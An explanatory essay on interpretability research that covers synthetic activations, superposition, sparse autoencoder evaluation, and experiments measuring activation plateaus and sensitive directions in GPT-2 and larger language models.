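# Synthetic activations as tests of interpretability methods

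## What synthetic activations are and why researchers build them

A synthetic activation is a vector (a list of numbers) that a researcher builds by a set procedure to stand in for the numbers a neural network computes internally when it processes an input. Researchers use synthetic activations in interpretability, the field that studies what a trained network represents and how it uses those representations. They have built tools for finding the properties that a language model represents, but nobody has a list of those properties to check the tools against. Researchers can check the tools on synthetic activations because they choose the properties each vector represents before building it.

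### Activations, features and superposition

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network holds for one token at one layer. In GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models, this vector has 768 entries and there are twelve layers. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Each transformer layer reads the vector it receives and adds something to it rather than replacing it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that what an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, shows that some layers write features into a small part of the residual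 stream and later layers read them from it.

A feature is a property that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried three definitions of the word and were not fully happy with any of them. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. A feature can still be a very complicated function of the text, because the hypothesis covers only the step from features to activation.

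Text has far more properties worth representing than the vector has entries. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a model stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. When one feature is active, the overlapping ones then look slightly active too, which is called interference. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together.

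Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were nearly always active. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The researchers said they had to invent the input data because they had no ground truth for features.

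### Sparse autoencoders, and what their scores leave open

If activations are sums of feature directions, one would like to run the sum backwards. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early application to language models, starts from exactly this picture: activations as sparse combinations of unknown, ground-truth feature vectors. An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation a into a list f of strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation â of the activation:

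f = ReLU(W_enc (a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f corresponds to one latent, a learned unit of the SAE, whose direction is a column of the matrix W_dec. The two b's are learned constant offsets. Training lowers the reconstruction error, the squared distance between a and â, while keeping f mostly zero. Some SAEs enforce this sparsity by penalizing the size of f, while TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the others to zero. L0 is the average number of latents active at once.

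The two obvious metrics for a trained SAE are its reconstruction error and its L0. Neither directly measures how well the SAE recovers the language model's features, because nobody knows what those features are. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) describes the metrics in use as "only conjecturally correlated" with recovering the true features.

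The conjecture can fail badly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained four types of SAE on them, each with the right number of latents and the right L0. In the more realistic of their two settings, where some features are far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. Explained variance restates reconstruction error as a score, where 100% is perfect and 0% is no better than always guessing the average activation. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and TopK, the best, recovered 43%. Someone who saw only the explained variance could not have known that TopK had recovered far more of the directions than the others.

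Researchers can't compute a recovery rate on real activations, the ones a language model produces when it processes text. Korznikov and colleagues therefore used a cruder check, training SAEs whose directions or firing patterns were held at or near random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.79 on reconstruction, against 0.85 for normal ones, and 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated rating of how interpretable the latents are. The mildest restriction still let a direction turn by up to about 37 degrees, so "random" describes that version only loosely. Even so, a good score on a metric that barely separates the two groups is weak evidence that an SAE has learned the right directions.

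There are other ways to work around the missing answers. Makelov and colleagues used a narrow task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They computed a reference dictionary from the properties known to matter there (which name is which, and which comes first) and compared SAEs with it. This works on a real model, but researchers have to supply a new list of properties for each task. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead derived what SAEs of different sizes should have in common if true features exist. On two large text-embedding models, they found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all the larger SAEs, up to 131,072 latents. This is encouraging for the idea of true features, but SAEs that agree with each other may not agree with the model.

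### The recipe, and an example by hand

Synthetic data remove the problem by fixing the answers first. The standard recipe, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, write it, is the linear representation hypothesis turned into a procedure:

a = c1 d1 + c2 d2 + ... + cN dN + b

The researcher first chooses feature directions d1 to dN, each of length 1, and optionally a constant vector b, and keeps these fixed for all samples. For each sample, the researcher randomly selects which features are active, then randomly draws a coefficient for each of them. The coefficients of all other features are zero. The synthetic activation a is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its coefficient, plus b if there is one. The directions and coefficients together are the ground truth. Synthetic datasets differ mostly in how the coefficients are drawn, since the researcher can make some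 features rare or make certain features appear together.

Two dimensions and three features are enough to show why going backwards is hard. Take

- d1 = (1, 0)
- d2 = (−0.5, 0.866)
- d3 = (−0.5, −0.866)

which point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, and let b be zero. Suppose feature 1 is active with strength 2, feature 3 with strength 1, and feature 2 not at all. The coefficients are (2, 0, 1), and the activation is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−0.5, −0.866) = (1.5, −0.866).

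We can try to recover the coefficients from the vector alone. The natural first attempt is projection, which multiplies a with each direction entry by entry and adds up the products. This gives 1.5 for feature 1, which is too low. Feature 2 gets a large negative value, −1.5, although it is absent, and feature 3 gets 0, so it seems absent although it is active.

All the errors come from interference between the directions. Any two of the three directions have a dot product of −0.5, so each reading equals the true coefficient minus half the sum of the other two. For feature 3 that is 1 − 0.5 × (2 + 0) = 0. Passing the readings through a ReLU corrects feature 2, whose negative reading becomes zero, but leaves feature 3 at 0 instead of 1. Shi and colleagues use the same triangle in their survey and note that when only one feature is active, the ReLU returns every coefficient exactly, however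 strong the feature is.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats linear storage and linear reading as separate assumptions, because a network can store features by adding them together without any guarantee that a linear projection can recover them. Shi and colleagues give an even smaller example, with two features pointing in opposite directions. If each is independently active 1% of the time, a decoder with a ReLU recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature, while the best linear decoder recovers half.

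The triangle poses a second problem, even for a better decoder. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three coefficients leaves the activation a unchanged. For example, the coefficients (2, 0, 1), (3, 1, 2) and (12, 10, 11) all produce (1.5, −0.866). Three equal coefficients produce the zero vector, which is also the activation for an input with no features, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

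The vector alone does not determine the right answer, so researchers usually add a preference for sparsity and choose the explanation with the fewest active features. Sparsity is not enough in this example. Subtracting 1 from every coefficient of (2, 0, 1) gives (1, −1, 0), and subtracting 2 gives (0, −2, −1), both of which also have two active features. Penalizing the sum of the coefficients' absolute values would favor a wrong answer, since that sum is 2 for (1, −1, 0) and 3 for the true coefficients, (2, 0, 1). If coefficients must also be zero or positive, only (2, 0, 1) remains. Korznikov and colleagues include both sparsity and non-negativity when they describe what an SAE is meant to recover, and the ReLU in the encoder enforces non-negativity.

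So far the directions were taken as known, but an SAE also has to learn them, and it can reconstruct every input perfectly with directions that are all wrong. Turning the whole triangle by 30 degrees gives the directions (0.866, 0.5), (−0.866, 0.5) and (0, −1), none of which is a true feature. But 1.732 times the first plus 1.732 times the third is (1.5, −0.866) again, and every point in the plane is a non-negative sum of at most two of the turned directions. An SAE that had learned them could therefore have zero reconstruction error, with the right number of latents and never more than two active. Inputs with a single active feature distinguish the two dictionaries, because the true directions describe such an input with one coefficient and the turned ones need two. Sparse enough data can therefore show which dictionary is right, but only if the comparison takes sparsity into account as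 well as reconstruction.

Peng and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose that at most K features are active on any input, that the coefficients vary richly enough over every combination of K features, and that the directions are spread out enough that no two sparse combinations give the same vector. Then no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity reproduces every activation exactly, and neither does any sparser one. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many features per input. The triangle meets the condition on the directions when only one feature is active at a time, but not when two can be, because the coefficients (2, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0) give the same vector. The theorem concerns exact solutions and doesn't guarantee that training will find them. The low recovery rates reported by Korznikov and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't.

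### Two uses

Researchers use synthetic activations in two different ways. In one, the vectors are training and test data for a feature-finding method, and no language model is involved. The researcher generates many vectors, trains an SAE on them as if they had come from a language model, and compares the latents with the ground truth, checking whether they point in the right directions and are active on the right samples. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives this direct comparison as the reason for using synthetic vectors, and adds that typical real data do not allow it. The datasets range from a handful of features to the 16,384 of SynthSAEBench. Researchers can also use them to check the metrics used on real models, as in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026).

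Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. The linear representation hypothesis holds in the data by construction, as SAEs were designed to assume, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. Success is weaker evidence because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a good score establishes that the method recovers features from the chosen generator, and applying that result to a trained network would require knowing how that network's features behave.

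The other use needs a working language model. The researcher replaces a residual-stream activation at an early layer with a synthetic vector, runs the remaining layers, and measures the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) did this with GPT-2 small, changing the vector at layer 1 and measuring the effect after layer 11, the last layer. Some of the vectors were sums of SAE latents. Others were covariance-matched random activations, which are drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations and so reproduce their overall spread but not their finer structure. If the later layers respond to a synthetic activation as they do to a real one, the method used to build it has presumably captured what those layers depend on; if not, it has missed something.

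This second use offers no ground truth about features, because the directions in the sum are an SAE's latents, and it is uncertain whether those are the model's features. It does give researchers access to the model's own computation, and some properties of activations exist only there. One is the activation plateau, a region around an activation in which changing the vector barely affects the model's later layers or output. To find a plateau, a researcher has to change the vector slightly and measure how the later layers respond. This isn't possible with a synthetic dataset for training SAEs, because its vectors don't come with any later layers. Passing a changed vector through the SAE would only measure the SAE.

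Inserting vectors from such a dataset into a model wouldn't help either. SynthSAEBench's vectors would fit into GPT-2 small, since both use 768 dimensions, but its feature directions start as random draws and have no relation to the directions that GPT-2's layers learned to use. Researchers therefore couldn't learn anything about the features behind the vectors from how the model responded to them.

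## The first measurement of plateaus around real activations in GPT-2

The experiments that insert synthetic activations into GPT-2 go back to an interim report from July 2024, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* by Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel. Heimersheim ran the report's experiments at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, with advice from Mendel, and asked readers to point out mistakes or trivial explanations. A reader soon argued that the results could be explained without the theory behind them, and by September Heimersheim and Daniel Lee had found a flaw in one of the experiments.

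### Why a network might ignore small changes

Theories of computation in superposition motivated this measurement. Interference between overlapping features is tolerable if the network only stores the features and decodes them once, but it's worse if successive layers compute with them, because each layer takes in the previous layer's errors and adds its own.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how a network could compute with features in superposition. In their basic task, a single layer computes, for every pair of m features, whether both are present. The number of neurons it needs grows only as m^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, while 1,000^(2/3) is 100. To extend this to deep networks, they added "error correction" layers, which let a network of width d emulate a circuit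 of width about d^1.5.

The simplest way to correct errors is with a threshold. If later layers treat every reading below 1 as zero, a spurious reading of 0.3 disappears and a real one of 5 gets through. These proofs are about networks that the researchers designed, and it's less clear what trained networks do. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts a dispute over a network with 50 neurons that must compute 100 sparse features. One group argued that the standard training method produces a network that relies mostly on a term mixing the features together. Another group then obtained genuine computation in superposition by changing the training loss.

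Heimersheim and Mendel derived two predictions for GPT-2. They assumed that a real activation contains roughly 100 active features out of perhaps 20,000. A random change to the vector should then spread over many features and move each only slightly. In 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a dot product of about 0.036 with any given feature direction, so a random push of length 10 changes that feature's reading by about 0.36, compared with 10 for a push of the same length along the feature itself. If the network has thresholds, small random pushes should have almost no effect, and pushes that concentrate on a few features should take effect at a shorter length.

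Heimersheim admitted that this is tidier than what he saw. When he fed random directions into an SAE, between 10 and 20,000 latents became active, most often around 30. He wasn't sure the SAE's encoder was the right tool for the question, though.

### The measurement

The inputs were 10-token passages from OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. For each passage, Heimersheim changed the last token's residual-stream activation just before layer 1 (the second of GPT-2 small's twelve layers, which are numbered from 0), then ran the rest of the model.

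He changed the activation a in two ways. In the straight version he added a growing multiple of a direction d, which he had scaled to the same length as a:

a(α) = a + α d, with α running from 0 to 1

In the constant-norm version he turned the vector without changing its length:

a(θ) = cos(θ) a + sin(θ) |a| u, with θ running from 0° to 180°

Here |a| is the length of a, and u is a vector of length 1, perpendicular to a, that sets the direction in which a turns. The second version separates the effect of direction from the effect of size.

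The main measure of the model's response was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its next-token probabilities before and after the change. If p_i is the original probability of token i and q_i the new one, then

KL = Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

which is zero when nothing has changed. For a model that was certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.5 means that the token's probability has dropped from 100% to about 61%. Heimersheim also compared the activations in a late layer before and after the change, by distance and by cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors).

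### The simplest synthetic activation

To find out whether real activations are special, he needed something to compare them with. He used covariance-matched random activations, which are about the simplest synthetic activations one could take seriously. The recipe is to measure the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of many real activations, find a matrix L such that L Lᵀ = Σ, and compute

r = μ + L z

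where z is a list of 768 independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

The resulting vectors keep the mean and covariance of real activations but lose everything else, including sparsity. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of inputs, always with strength 10. Its mean is 0.1 and its standard deviation is about 1. Values drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation are almost always between −2 and 2, are negative nearly half the time, and are practically never near 10. A covariance-matched activation therefore contains small positive or negative amounts of every feature, whereas a real activation contains a few features strongly and lacks the rest.

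Matching the covariance still matters a great deal. Heimersheim also tried isotropic random directions, where all directions are equally likely, and GPT-2's output was much less sensitive to them. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. An isotropic perturbation doesn't follow this pattern, and much of its length is probably in directions that make little difference to the later layers.

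### Plateaus and sensitive directions

GPT-2's output was stable around real activations. In the constant-norm example that Heimersheim and Mendel show, the KL divergence barely changed until they had turned the activation by about 40 degrees, which moves it by 68% of its own length. When they applied the same kind of perturbation to a covariance-matched random activation, the KL divergence rose immediately.

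This flat region is the activation plateau, also called a stable region in some later work. Once the change is large enough, the response rises suddenly. Giglemiani and colleagues call this rise a blowup.

Both kinds of starting point have the same mean and covariance, so the plateau must depend on something these two statistics don't capture. The experiment can't show what that is, because covariance-matched activations lack sparsity and every other regularity of real activations beyond the mean and covariance. Heimersheim conceded that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves oddly on vectors unlike any it normally produces.

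The other experiment always started from a real activation and pushed it towards either a covariance-matched random activation or the real activation of an unrelated passage. Heimersheim called the second kind of direction "poor man's feature directions", because the difference between two real activations should consist of a couple of hundred features, about half of them with a negative sign. In all the examples shown, the output changed sooner when the push was towards another real activation than towards a random one, whether the path was straight or kept the norm constant.

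This is a difference in directional sensitivity. A direction is more sensitive if a smaller push along it is enough to cause a blowup. Heimersheim measured this by recording the angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5. The histograms of these angles separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though less clearly than he had expected from the individual curves.

He also tested directions between one real target and two random ones by blending them. The unblended real target needed the smallest turn, which suggested that searching for the most sensitive directions might find features. But he tested only two ways of departing from the real target, in a space of 768 dimensions.

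### The flaw in the direction baseline

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that these directions did two things at once. To push an activation a towards a target x, one adds a multiple of x − a. The new vector is

a + t (x − a) = (1 − t) a + t x

so the push adds some of the target and also removes some of the original. Say a contains the feature "French text" with strength 4 and x contains "mentions a dog" with strength 4. Halfway there, the vector has French at 2 and dog at 2. If the output has changed by then, the cause may be the dog that arrived or the French that left.

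This makes the comparison unfair with any direction that leaves the original activation intact, such as that of a single SAE latent. Lee and Heimersheim therefore proposed "mixture" directions, which are differences between two activations unrelated to a. If x1 contains the dog feature and x2 contains the feature "sports" at strength 4, then adding half of x1 − x2 leaves French at 4, raises dog to 2, and puts sports at −2. The negative value is a flaw, since negative features are probably not very meaningful to the model, but the mixture direction removes nothing from the original.

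They compared five kinds of direction:

| Direction | Formula | Removes some of the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | a random direction | no |
| Covariance-matched difference | r − a | yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | r1 − r2 | no |
| Real difference | x − a | yes |
| Real mixture | x1 − x2 | no |

Each r is a covariance-matched random activation, and each x is a real activation from another place in the text. Heimersheim and Mendel had compared the two difference directions with each other. Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations before layer 6 at every token of 16,000 passages of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens in total, and averaged the KL divergence over all of them. Rerunning the five-way comparison with 15 million tokens gave the same result.

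Both difference directions changed the output more than the corresponding mixtures, so removing part of the original activation has a large effect by itself. As before, real differences had a larger effect than covariance-matched differences. But mixtures, which don't remove the original, had almost the same effect whether they were made with real activations or covariance-matched random draws. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that the subtraction had probably influenced the earlier finding. Heimersheim added a note to the July report saying that he was now less confident in the direction results, because baseline effects might largely explain them.

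I̶t̶ The correction doesn't settle the matter completely.

Lee and Heimersheim only pushed along straight lines. In the constant-norm version, only the part of the direction perpendicular to *a* affects which way the vector turns, so subtracting *a* from the target makes no difference. Real targets had the larger effect there too. Averaging over millions of tokens also blurs the shape of individual curves, where a plateau is visible. An earlier forum version of Lee and Heimersheim's paper includes a check at layer 2, where difference directions again had the larger effect on the output, though the difference was minimal when measured by distance in the last layer.

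The plateau result is less likely to be an artifact. The pushes in that experiment also removed part of the starting vector, but this makes the output change more, so it should shorten a plateau around a real activation rather than create one.

Later evidence for sensitive directions came from better stand-ins for features. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) used contrastive directions, which are differences between the average activations of two sets of prompts that differ in one concept, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. In three newer and larger models, the plateau ended at much smaller angles for pushes along these directions than for pushes along differences between the activations of randomly chosen prompts. The random differences were computed without subtracting the original activation, so this comparison avoids the earlier flaw.

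### Gurnee's result under the new baseline

The choice of baseline also changed the interpretation of a widely discussed result about SAEs. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Wes Gurnee (2024) replaced activations in GPT-2 small with either their SAE reconstructions or random points equally far from the original activations. For SAEs trained on the residual stream, the reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer.

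Gurnee ruled out some simple causes. SAE reconstructions tend to be too short, but rescaling the original activation to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at a single token, so errors compounding across tokens did not explain it. The size of the gap also varied a lot. When he compared reconstructions with 500 random points drawn for the same token, many reconstructions were about as harmless as the random points and many others were far worse.

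Gurnee's random points were isotropic, and he listed this first among the possible explanations. If activations occupied only 500 of 1,000 dimensions and the model mostly ignored the rest, much of an isotropic error would lie in the ignored dimensions and have little effect. A commenter suggested an explanation more favorable to SAEs, based on error correction. If an SAE has learned roughly the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its errors are concentrated on a few features and exceed the error-correction thresholds, while random errors don't. Gurnee liked the argument but thought it couldn't fully explain the results, because it predicts that reconstructions should always be among the worst points at their distance, and the variation was too large for that.

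Lee and Heimersheim reran the comparison. Against isotropic points, they found the same gap as Gurnee. Against points in the mixture directions, the reconstructions were generally much closer to the baseline, and at layer 6 the two were nearly equal for SAEs with a range of L0 values. Results at other layers varied considerably, and they could not explain why. Most of the apparent abnormality therefore seems to come from using a baseline that disturbs the model too little. But the SAEs' errors still do about as much damage as random changes of the same size in the more realistic mixture directions.

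Single SAE latents look less special against the same baseline. Pushing along latents changed the output more than an isotropic push in every group tested, but whether it had a larger effect than the covariance-matched mixture depended on the type of SAE and its L0. Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had more effect. That could mean they are closer to the model's features, but the forum version also notes that they may just line up better with the directions in which activations vary most.

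### Whether plateaus are evidence of error correction

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the theory paper with Hänni and Mendel, commented on the July report that its results would follow even without superposition. He assumed only that the model behaves correctly on normal text, where the correct behavior rarely depends on small variations of the input, and that it reads information off along particular directions.

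Plateaus follow from the first assumption. Suppose a model answers the same exam question several times, each time after a different set of worked examples. Its activations will be similar but not identical, and if it gets the answer right each time, its output can't depend much on the differences. Nothing in training requires similar stability around vectors that never occur, such as covariance-matched random ones. Sensitive directions follow from the second assumption, since a random push in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any direction the model reads from. Chan regarded the experiments mainly as a check that the measuring techniques work.

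Heimersheim agreed that the results don't distinguish a network with superposition from one without it. But he thought Chan had explained why a good model should be stable, not what mechanism makes it stable. He considered whether the stability might arise only when the model converts its last activation into probabilities. But the difference between real and random directions disappeared when he made the change at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the distances measured in late layers also suggested that the disturbance stays small inside the network. Something in the layers in between must therefore be suppressing it, and he was willing to call this error correction even if it has nothing to do with superposition.

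I think this reply works, but at the price of a weaker claim.

"Error correction" in this broad sense covers any mechanism that dampens small changes, whereas the theory predicts one that suppresses all changes except those along feature directions.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested the narrower prediction by pushing along mixtures of two directions. Let s1 and s2 be the pushes needed to end the plateau along each direction alone, and x1 and x2 the amounts of each in a mixture that just ends it. They fitted the exponent p in

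(x1 / s1)^p + (x2 / s2)^p = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the push matters, after adjusting for how sensitive each direction is. Such a response can single out at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, which is too few for superposition. If p is above 2, a push that mixes the two directions must be larger than a push along either one alone to have the same effect, as we would expect if each feature has something like its own threshold.

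For contrastive directions in Google's Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 and the median 2.30. For differences between randomly paired prompts, the average was 2.05. The contrastive result replicated in five other models. The effect is modest. With p at 2.3 and two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go about 5% further than a single direction. The true p may be higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. In a small artificial network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell towards 2 as the tested direction rotated away from them.

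This goes beyond Chan's two assumptions, since reading along particular directions doesn't by itself make p exceed 2. But a network with a separate threshold for each of a few non-overlapping features would presumably show the same pattern, so the result doesn't prove superposition. In their forum summary of the paper, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say they cannot show computation in superposition directly. They also say that searching for directions with the highest p found some that don't otherwise behave like features.

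Plateaus may also have another origin. Training may have made the model robust, so that all activations within a broad region lead to the same later activations. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, and the later layers may move a slightly displaced vector back onto that surface. In that case, a plateau would reflect how close a vector is to the surface, and a synthetic activation could contain all the right features but have no plateau around it.

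## How large the plateaus are and which parts of the network make them

Pushing an activation in a random direction shows where its plateau ends, but not what lies beyond it. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved step by step from one real activation to another and measured the model's output along the way. They often found two plateaus separated by a narrow boundary.

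### From one real activation to another

The method needs two prompts, pA and pB. Janiak and colleagues recorded the residual-stream activation after the first layer at the last token of each prompt. Call these activations A and B. They then ran the model on pA, but replaced A with a blend of the two:

A + α (B − A), for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1

Let F(X) be the residual stream after the last layer when X is the inserted vector. The change in the output is

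d(α) = |F(A) − F(A + α (B − A))|

They divided this by d(1), so every curve starts at 0 and ends at 1. If the output changed evenly along the path, the curve would be a straight line with a slope of 1. If A and B lie on separate plateaus, the curve stays near 0, jumps, and then stays near 1.

Janiak and colleagues tested OLMo with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. They drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books and plotted the median curve for each model. Larger models had sharper jumps, measured by the steepest slope along the path. The earlier tokens were always those of pA, so B was placed in a context it didn't come from, and the last point of each curve isn't quite the model's output for pB.

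Training has a similar effect to size. The curves were close to straight in OLMo models with random starting weights and became sharper during training. The sharpening leveled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 7-billion-parameter one. These models therefore acquire plateaus through training, not from the transformer design alone.

A median curve can sharpen because existing boundaries get narrower or because more pairs have a boundary between them. To see which it was, Janiak and colleagues took a grid of synthetic activations from the plane through three real activations, inserted each one into OLMo-7B, and colored it by how close its output was to the outputs of the three real activations. At the start of training, the colors blended smoothly. Later they formed solid patches with increasingly sharp edges, and in some planes a patch seemed to split in two, so both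 explanations may be partly right.

The researchers also found smoother jumps when they inserted the blends after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they didn't explain why. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have since measured plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, though they turned activations towards chosen directions rather than blending pairs. The earlier exception may have come from the method or from the particular Gemma model.

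### The evidence that regions follow meaning

Janiak and colleagues suggest that the regions correspond to differences in meaning. They wrote three pairs of similar prompts and three pairs of dissimilar ones, and the prompts in each pair differed only in the last token. One similar pair described a cloud rising from an old book and ended in "mist" or "dust", while one dissimilar pair described the house at the end of the street and ended in "very" or "in". In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for the similar pairs were close to straight, while those for the dissimilar pairs had a flat stretch on either side of a jump. The difference was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models, and they guess that this is because better models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

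There are only six pairs, and their labels are debatable. "She picked up the phone to call her" and "call him" count as dissimilar, although they mean nearly the same thing. The model's next-token predictions do differ a lot, with "mom" most likely after the first and a period most likely after the second. "Students flipped through pages of" and "pages in" count as similar.

A larger analysis has the same problem. The researchers sorted many pairs of book passages by the steepest slope of their curves. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with a slope above 10 had different ones. They took this as support for a link with meaning. But in one low-slope pair, one passage is about a man striking up a tune and the other is about the sale of furniture, and they share only their last word, "the". The vectors come from the last position after only one layer,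 when they probably still depend mostly on the token itself, so A and B may have been close together from the start. In more than half of the high-slope examples the paper prints, one passage ends in a line break.

The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that the regions separate activations that lead to different next tokens. Janiak and colleagues report some direct support. In the dissimilar pairs, the model's preference between the two likely next tokens switched in much the same way as the overall output did. The two claims overlap because the next token often depends on a passage's meaning, but a region could also group passages that share only their grammar. The researchers call their experiments preliminary in a workshop version of the paper, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024).

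### Regions and polytopes

An older method divides a ReLU network's input space into regions according to which neurons are on and which are off. As long as no neuron switches, the network is just a linear function plus a constant. The inputs that share one on-off pattern form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and crossing a side switches a neuron. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed these polytopes as basic units for understanding networks. They call the on-off pattern a spline code, and they predicted more polytope boundaries between inputs of different classes than between inputs of the same class.

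Janiak and colleagues concluded that a stable region, seen as a plateau in the output curve, contains many polytopes (regions within which no neuron switches on or off). They tested Qwen2-0.5B, whose last layer has 4,864 gates (units that control how much of a signal passes). Qwen2's gates are smooth rather than strictly on or off, so the researchers used the sign of each gate as a substitute and compared the signs at the start and end of a path. The output curve showed a single jump, which would correspond to one neuron switching if each plateau were a single polytope, but typically hundreds or thousands of gates had changed sign.

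This count is a lower bound on the boundaries crossed, because it ignores the other layers and misses gates that switch twice. But it doesn't show where on the path the gates switched. The last layer comes after almost all the processing. If the vectors reaching it barely move within a plateau, few of its gates can switch there, and most may have switched during the jump. Counting sign changes inside one plateau, especially in early layers, would be a better test. The conclusion is probably still right, since the inserted vector moves a long way before the output changes much, and presumably switches many early gates. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not estimate the size or number of regions directly.

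### Plateaus build up over the layers

In *Activation Plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) studied which parts of GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model, produce the flat stretches and the jump. They used pairs of texts that differed only in the last token.

They changed the interpolation slightly. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the blend is 29% shorter than either end. To avoid unusually short vectors, Shinkle and Heimersheim turned the direction gradually from one activation to the other and separately changed the length in even steps. They also used a different measure of the response:

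d = |x − A| / (|x − A| + |x − B|)

Here x is the activation at some later layer during the interpolation, and A and B are now the activations at that same layer for the two unaltered texts. d is 0 when x equals A, 1 when x equals B and 0.5 when x is equally far from both. If x is 1 away from A and 9 away from B, d is 0.1. d cannot detect whether x has moved far from both A and B, because it is 0.5 whether x is 5 or 500 away from each of them.

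For some pairs of texts, d rose in a fairly straight line, without a plateau. Shinkle and Heimersheim illustrate their experiments with one pair of each kind and concentrate on the one with plateaus, so their results explain how plateaus arise but not how common they are.

The first experiment inserted the blends at one early layer and recorded d at every later one. The plateaus became flatter and the boundary sharper with each successive layer. The second experiment always recorded d at the last layer and varied where the blends were inserted. Earlier insertion gave flatter plateaus. Both results could be due to the distance between the two layers or to certain layers being special, so the third experiment kept the distance fixed and varied the position of the pair. Plateaus appeared even late in the model, although early layers sharpened them somewhat more than late ones. The number of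 layers in between seems to be the main factor, and all the layers contribute.

### The MLPs are responsible

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then uses a row of neurons to process each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the residual stream.

Shinkle and Heimersheim replaced the output of the attention block at each layer with its average over all the interpolation steps, so that the block added the same vector at every step. This changed the curves little, but when they did the same to the MLP blocks, the plateaus disappeared. Variation in the MLP outputs is therefore necessary for the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, and nearly enough to produce them without variation in the attention outputs.

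Attention could also have produced plateaus, as Shinkle pointed out in the comments, though it doesn't seem to have produced the ones they found. Attention blocks weight the other tokens with a softmax, a function that turns scores into weights that add up to 1. A token whose score is far below the rest gets a weight near 0, and one whose score is far above gets a weight near 1. In both cases, small changes to the score have almost no effect.

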